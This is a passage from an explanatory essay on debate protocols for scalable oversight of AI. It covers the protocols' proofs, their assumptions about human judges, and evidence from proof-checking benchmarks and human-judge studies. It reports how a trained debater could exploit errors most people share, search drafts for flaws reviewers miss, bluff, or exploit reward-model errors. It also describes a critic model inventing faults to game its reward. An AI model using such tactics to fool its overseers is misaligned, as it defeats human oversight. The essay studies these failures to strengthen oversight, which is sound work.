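An "all must hold" check gains nothing from the protocol. For a tree of such checks with 99 branches at each of three levels, ρ^d is 970,299, which equals the number of observations. Using more levels with fewer branches doesn't help. If Alice splits a transcript of T steps into two halves, both must be correct, so ρ is 2. She needs log₂ T levels to reach a single step, so ρ^d is 2^(log₂ T), which equals T. Most ordinary calculations and mathematical proofs have this "all must hold" structure.

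*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes making a delicate argument stable by providing many independent pieces of evidence for each step and taking a majority vote. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish this separately. The paper also suggests using proofs in a language such as Lean for mathematical sub-claims and debate for questions of evidence.

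### What the judge still has to trust

The new protocol avoids several weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each question instead of an average over many, and Bob uses the same rule against every Alice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both players and argues that this should make training more stable, but reports no training experiments. In a single run, however, sampling isn't always Bob's best reply. If he recognises a false sub-claim, he does better to pick it every time, because the sampling rule only guarantees him a minimum chance.

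Bob's part is also mechanical enough for the judge's computer to carry out, since it consists of solving a linear program and drawing random numbers. The judge therefore doesn't have to trust a second AI system to find or report errors. The program can have nearly 2^q constraints, one for each sensitive block, so solving it is practical only if q is small or the rule f has a simple structure. For a majority vote, the weights are simple enough to work out by hand.

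The judge has to trust how Alice divides the claim. The proof assumes that correct answers to the sub-claims always lead to the correct conclusion. If Alice can choose the 99 papers, she could leave out those that disagree with her and then answer truthfully about the rest. The agreed rule has to reject such a list, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires that people can easily verify that it does. In a field with thousands of papers, checking that a list is complete or fairly chosen may be as hard as checking the papers themselves.

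### The cost of checking an untrusted certificate

The weights that guide Bob solve an older problem about certificates. Suppose someone gives an inspector a list of claimed values for hidden bits, and a rule f applied to those values gives a certain conclusion. The inspector doesn't trust the list but can look up the true value of any bit. How many bits must the inspector look up to have a reasonable chance of noticing when f gives a different conclusion on the true values?

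*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that the dual program is essentially the *randomised certificate complexity* that Scott Aaronson defined in 2008, which measures how many checks this kind of spot-checking needs. An inspector who must be certain that a majority of 99 bits are 1 has to confirm 50 of them, whether 50 or 66 are listed as 1. An inspector who accepts some risk needs far fewer checks with the longer list. If 66 bits are listed as 1 and the conclusion is false, an inspector who checks three of them at random will find an error at least 59 per cent of the time. If only 50 are listed, the inspector needs 25 checks for an even chance of finding an error.

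Alice's list of sub-answers is a certificate of this kind. But Bob can't look up the true value of a sub-claim, so he asks her to defend it with another list. This multiplies ρ at each level.

### Why better rules would not help

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better with the same tree of sub-claims, if human judgement is a black box. The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single honest checker that sees the whole tree. This checker can exchange any messages with Alice and may ask the oracle m questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers. The questions at the bottom of the tree must all be different, because a question repeated 99 times would need only one check.

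Suppose every step of the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ when all the answers are correct. Then for any such checker there is another possible set of human answers that reverses the main conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases, the checker needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

questions.

The proof uses a sensitive block chosen at random, in proportion to the weights w_B from the first linear program. Any particular answer is in this block with probability at most 1/ρ. Repeating the choice inside each selected sub-claim gives a set of questions at the bottom of the tree, and any particular question is in that set with probability at most 1/ρ^d. A checker that asks m questions therefore has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking one in the set, averaged over the possible sets, so for some set the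 chance is no higher than that. Reversing people's answers to exactly the questions in that set changes the main conclusion, but the checker can notice only by asking one of them, as in the argument about a single prover and the contract.

In the tree of papers, such a set contains 17 of the 66 favourable answers at each level, so it contains 4,913 (17³) of the 287,496 favourable observations, or about 1 in 58.5. A checker that is right 99 per cent of the time needs at least 58 questions, compared with the protocol's 293.

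The basic protocol is consistent with this lower bound, even though its judge asks only one question. Bob has already predicted the human answers throughout the transcript, and the bound counts his questions as well as the judge's. It applies to the total work on the honest side, not to how many times the protocol must consult a person.

The bound also depends on the tree, and Alice might find another argument for the same claim with more supporting evidence and a lower ρ. Human judgement also may not behave like a black box. If Bob has learned that small studies in a field usually fail to replicate, he can check those first and find errors more often than the bound allows. The paper leaves open whether a protocol could exploit such knowledge or limits on Alice's computing power.

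## Do real judges and models meet the assumptions?

A debate about a witness reaches the right verdict if the checker rejects every witness for a false claim, the debaters can predict human answers, and Bob finds the error whenever there is one. No published experiment seems to run the witness protocol as Brown-Cohen and colleagues specified it. The review of experiments in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, lists three studies of other forms of debate and one training method that resembles debate. The evidence on each assumption therefore comes from other tasks, mostly checking mathematical proofs and answering multiple-choice questions.

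### Mistakes that most people share

A majority vote corrects mistakes that only a minority of people make. Suppose 60 per cent of people miss a subtle contradiction. A majority of five then misses it 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time, because adding voters makes the result more likely to match what most people think, which in this case is wrong.

The theorems still hold in this case, because the model defines the correct answer as whatever people would say. Alice should therefore win under that definition with a contract that most people wrongly approve.

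Take the brief in which requirement 31, unlimited liability for late delivery, conflicts with the cap in requirement 12. Alice could word clause 31 as a promise to "make good" any loss that a late delivery causes. Suppose most readers don't think of this as liability, although a court would. Bob correctly predicts that people will find the two clauses consistent, so he has no false entry to report.

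A wording like this may be rare, but Alice can search for it. Suppose most people would miss the conflict in only 1 of every 1,000 possible drafts. If Alice writes 5,000 independent drafts, the chance that at least one would pass is above 99 per cent, and she can submit one that she expects people to approve. No contract can satisfy this brief, so every contract that passes has a flaw that people overlook.

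Alice doesn't have to intend any of this. Training that rewards her for winning discourages the contradictions people notice but not the ones they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) likewise argues that when AI systems carry out safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper also predicts that AI systems will make errors that don't resemble human ones, in which case experience of checking colleagues' work would be a poor guide.

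A conclusion can be wrong even when each answer behind it is correct. Suppose a checker counts how many of 99 studies support a claim, and people correctly judge that 66 sound studies do. If 40 of the 66 rely on the same faulty survey, the count greatly overstates the evidence, yet Bob can't point to a wrong step unless the checker asks where each study got its data. The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this as a reason debate may fail, since existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

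### Letting Bob overrule some human answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues pose the open problem of whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong on some questions, either a random set or an arbitrary set of limited size. Irving takes up this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

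His remedy lets Bob choose a set of questions and replace the human answers to them with his own. The set can be at most a fraction ε of μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such replacement. Bob could then overrule the mistaken yes on clauses 12 and 31, and Alice would lose.

But a dishonest Bob can also overrule correct answers. If μ gives equal weight to the contract's 820 questions and ε is 1/820, he can defeat any contract, however good, by changing one yes to a no. If a claim needs a yes on more than half of the 820 questions and has 738, he must change 328 yeses, or 40 per cent of all the answers, to defeat it. Irving's rule therefore works for the same kind of claim as the robust checkers of Chen and colleagues, but not for claims that a single answer can overturn.

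It is also hard to choose μ, which could be the distribution of questions people ordinarily meet or of questions debaters put to them. People might be right about 99.9 per cent of ordinary questions while trained debaters steer most of their disputes into the remaining 0.1 per cent. A developer can observe the distribution of debaters' questions by running the trained debaters, but has no particular reason to expect people to be reliable on it.

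If μ covers far more questions than one debate raises, Bob can overrule too many answers. With a million equally likely questions and an ε of 0.1 per cent, he may overrule 1,000 answers, which is more than the contract needs in total. A commenter on the post raised this problem using a debate about whether a particular computer program ever halts. The oracle answers relevant to that debate are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so Bob could change every one of them. The objection depends on Bob choosing which answers to overrule after he has seen the question, and Irving's procedure does start with the question.

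Bob's set may be too large to write down, so Irving's procedure saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. To find out whether a question belongs to the set, the other parties ask Cliff and then reset him, so his answers can't change during the debate. They also sample questions from μ to check that he doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff has to work out in advance which answers will matter. Irving would prefer to build the set gradually during the debate but doesn't know how, because different parts of an argument may involve overlapping questions.

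Another commenter asked how an experiment could measure ε without true answers to compare with. One suggestion in reply was to give some questions to a larger, more expert team with more time, and count how often ordinary judges disagree with it. The other was to raise ε until the system can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly. The second method measures how much human error the developer can guard against while keeping the system useful, which may be less than the amount that occurs.

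In a later comment, Irving described debate as a fast way to evaluate a large computation, such as the full check of a contract. A developer then has to ask whether that computation would be safe if its answers were slightly altered, and whether debate training produces one of these altered versions. Systematic human bias can make the full check unsafe regardless of what training produces, though Irving thinks a better protocol might compensate for some kinds of bias. He was particularly concerned about plans to automate safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

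### Predicting what people would say

The debaters, Alice and Bob, fill in human answers without asking anyone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate how well AI systems can do this, and they leave open whether the theorems would still hold if the debaters consulted an approximately correct oracle O′.

The contract example shows roughly how good the approximation has to be. Suppose Alice submits a contract when she expects a yes to all 820 questions, and each prediction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. People would then approve the whole contract only 44 per cent of the time. If her error rate were 1 in 10,000, they would approve it 92 per cent of the time.

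Bob has a different problem, because he must choose one of 820 entries. Suppose the contract contains one contradiction that he always notices, but he also raises some false alarms that he can't tell apart from the real one.

| Bob's false-alarm rate per question | Expected false alarms | Chance that he names the real contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.2 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 68% |
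| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 | 96% |

A Bob who judges consistent clauses correctly 99 per cent of the time would lose most debates that he ought to win. He could do better by ranking his suspicions. The rules could also allow him up to 20 accusations, enough to cover all his suspicions in the first row more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If judgement is deterministic, this adds no risk for an honest Alice whose contract is good, because every accusation fails. The judge would ask at most 20 questions instead of one, still far fewer than 820.

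The mistakes that Alice and Bob share are more serious. If both predict a yes where people would say no, Bob doesn't object and nobody asks a person. The debaters get no correction, so further training on the same rules won't fix the mistake. Having people check a random sample of undisputed steps can reveal such mistakes. If people agree with the debaters on all 3,000 steps in a sample, the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. But this rate is an average over the witnesses Alice wrote before the check, and it may not apply to those she writes after more training.

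When judgement is noisy, Alice needs a different kind of accuracy, because she has to state what proportion of people would say yes. With the published constants and K = 1, her estimate has to be within 1/1,200 of the true proportion, or about 0.08 percentage points. The wide-margin checker with d = 5 relaxes this to 2.5 percentage points. A model that is typically off by one percentage point would meet only the second requirement.

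A developer might also want to save money by letting a model answer the judge's questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that training methods already rely on reward models, which learn to imitate human judgements from a limited number of examples. Alice could then win with a witness that exploits the reward model's own errors as well as those it copied from people.

### Finding the wrong step

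Proofs are a good test of Bob's job because experts can usually agree on where a proof goes wrong. Proofs also have the "all must hold" structure. One false claim in the middle can leave everything after it locally valid, with no visible sign of the error (*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, 2026).

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models find the first wrong step in a proof. They took 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and 200 university problems, had the older model GPT-4o write the proofs, and asked experts to mark the first error in each proof or confirm that there was none. The models then read each problem and proof and answered with either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step. To be scored as exact, an answer has to match the experts' mark, while the more lenient score only requires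 the model to be right about whether the proof was sound or flawed.

| Model | Olympiad: exact | Olympiad: sound or flawed | University: exact | University: sound or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 71.7% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 82.9% | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.7% | 76.0% | 61.0% | 76.5% |
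| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 48.0% | 71.1% | 72.0% | 82.0% |

On the olympiad problems, GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer for 253 proofs and was wrong about whether the proof was sound for 41. For the other 56, it correctly said that there was an error but named a different step than the experts did. Those 56 answers would satisfy a grader who only wants to know whether to accept the proof, but in a debate, Bob loses if the step he names turns out to be correct.

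These percentages aren't Bob's chances of winning. They include sound proofs, for which the right answer is "correct", and Bob can also win by naming a later step if it contains an error of its own. On the other hand, GPT-4o made its mistakes by accident, whereas a trained Alice would tend to make mistakes that Bob misses. Newer models may well do better than those in the table, but Alice would also be a newer model.

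The FaithSieve system helps a model find errors. It splits each step of a proof into smaller inferences and selects the suspicious ones. It then translates each of these into a formal statement for the proof assistant Lean and tries to prove or refute it. A Lean result counts only if a separate check finds that the translation means the same as the original. With this help, GPT-5.4's exact score rose from 72.3 to 81.4 per cent on the olympiad proofs and from 75.0 to 84.5 per cent on the university ones.

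Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, gained even more from the help. Its exact score on the olympiad proofs rose from 53.7 to 74.0 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.4's score without help. This suggests that a weaker Bob with good tools could sometimes check the work of a stronger Alice.

When Wang and colleagues removed the smaller inferences and made the system judge whole steps, GPT-5.4's exact score fell to 60.9 per cent. When they instead relaxed the check on meaning, it fell to 70.9 per cent, which is still below the score without any help. Both results bear on how Alice should write her transcript. One numbered step in an ordinary proof may contain a substitution, a new fact and a change of goal, and the reader must work out what each part depends on. The protocol requires Alice to separate these parts and the judge to know the inputs of each one.

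Outside mathematics, the basic protocol would require a lot of writing. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an AI system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, completely enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

A model that writes good proofs isn't necessarily good at finding errors in them. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares the mistakes that GPT-5.5 and a smaller model make in their own proofs with those they miss in other proofs. The models didn't reliably notice errors that they could avoid in their own writing. Nearly 90 per cent of the flawed proofs that they wrongly accepted contained errors of reasoning, such as unjustified leaps and circular arguments, or of structure, such as missing parts and wrong references to earlier steps. If Alice and Bob start as copies of one model, training Alice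 to write better proofs may leave Bob no better at checking them.

Most of these tests use problems with known solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduces a test based on AI systems' attempts at problems that mathematicians met in their own research. Referees recorded where each error was and what was wrong, so a researcher can tell whether a model rejects a proof for the right reason. The paper's checking methods also include a separate check that the proof addresses the assigned problem. A debate needs the same precaution, because a correct proof of a different theorem contains no wrong step for Bob to name. The checker M has to compare the theorem that w proves with the claim in x.

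### A writer, a critic and a critic of the critic

The closest thing to a large-scale trial of the witness protocol is a method for training models to write proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the AI company DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs, criticise them, and judge whether the criticisms are justified. These roles resemble Alice's witness, Bob's accusation and the judge's ruling, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls the method "debate-like".

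The critic reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. In the first stage of training, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the score experts had given the proof. So a critic that gave a bad proof the right score earned the full reward even if the faults it listed were not real.

To close this loophole, the researchers trained a second critic on experts' ratings of the first critic's reports. They then multiplied the first critic's reward by the second critic's rating, so the first critic no longer gained by inventing faults. The second critic's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. In a debate, the judge closes the loophole by examining the step that Bob names.

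The proof writer also assesses its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the assessment. If the proof is worthless, the writer earns 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. The witness protocol doesn't reward Alice for admitting failure. Without a valid witness, she loses whether she admits it or bluffs, so she may as well bluff and hope that Bob makes a mistake.

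The critic's incentives are also different. It gets the same reward for recognising a good proof as for exposing a bad one, and it isn't the writer's opponent. Both critics read the whole proof, whereas a judge in a debate reads only the disputed step. The method has no soundness theorem, and it uses no human judgement in the last two rounds of training.

In those rounds, the system labels new proofs automatically. It produces many criticisms of each proof and has the second critic review each criticism several times. A proof receives a low score if enough criticisms giving that score survive review, and a score of 1 if no criticism finds a legitimate fault. Repetition helps when the critic notices a fault only occasionally. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the fault, 64 attempts all miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But repetition has the same limit as majority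 votes among people. If the critic can't notice a certain kind of fault, all 64 attempts miss it, and the system labels the bad proof as correct and trains on it.

Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Experts also marked the final proofs. By their marking, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks. When the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its attempt.

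These results are good evidence that models can learn to propose, criticise and rule on criticisms in competition mathematics. They provide little evidence about shared human error, because skilled markers rarely agree on a wrong verdict about a competition proof. We can't assume the same of people judging contracts or research plans.

### How accurate are human judges?

Early experiments with debate gave the judge less information than the debaters. In work by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters argued about a text that the judge couldn't read in full, and they could support their case with quotations the judge knew were genuine. A verified quotation is somewhat like a checked step, since it settles one small point for certain. But the judge still had to weigh the arguments as a whole, and a debater didn't automatically lose for making one false statement.

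Both studies found that judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. But the experimenters made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would score 50 per cent. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested *open consultancy*, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. A judge who always trusts this adviser scores as well as the adviser does, so open consultancy is a much harder standard for debate to beat.

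Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that they know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than open consultancy with a frontier model. They also offer another explanation for an earlier success by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model answered factual questions better than either could alone. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, which gives good results without anyone catching the model in an error. The conversations that led to correct answers were shorter on average (4.5 human messages, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers), which fits this explanation.

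In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues tested a very short debate. Everyone could talk to GPT-3.5 about difficult two-choice questions, and half also saw an argument for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 69 per cent. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time.

Their main experiment gave people more time. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They stated their confidence before seeing any advice, after reading GPT-4's answer, and after about 20 minutes of online research. The experimenters had told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4 to help them test its answer.

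Participants with the research questions were right 73 per cent of the time and those without them 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given 75 per cent. After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

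Like Bob's accusation, the research questions point the judge to particular places. But the model that gave the answer also wrote the questions, and it had no incentive to expose its own mistakes. Experts who looked at the 12 wrong answers thought only 39 per cent of the accompanying questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

A debate about a witness makes the judge's task much narrower. For example, the judge might only have to decide whether clauses 12 and 31 of a contract are consistent, rather than whether the whole contract is sound. This helps only if people can answer the narrower question. In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute gives the example of judges who can't tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. A good checker would run the code instead of asking them. For a point of contract law, the judge might need a lawyer. Recchia and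 colleagues note that expert judges might show less bias than the non-experts they studied.

The protocol also makes it easy to hide Alice's answer and Bob's objection from the person who judges the disputed step, because the oracle's question contains only the two clauses. Hiding them removes the cue that seems to have misled the freelancers. People may still guess that they see only disputed clauses and become too ready to find fault, which would favour Bob. Mixing in undisputed clauses would make that guess less useful, and the answers on those clauses would also show how often Alice and Bob are wrong together.
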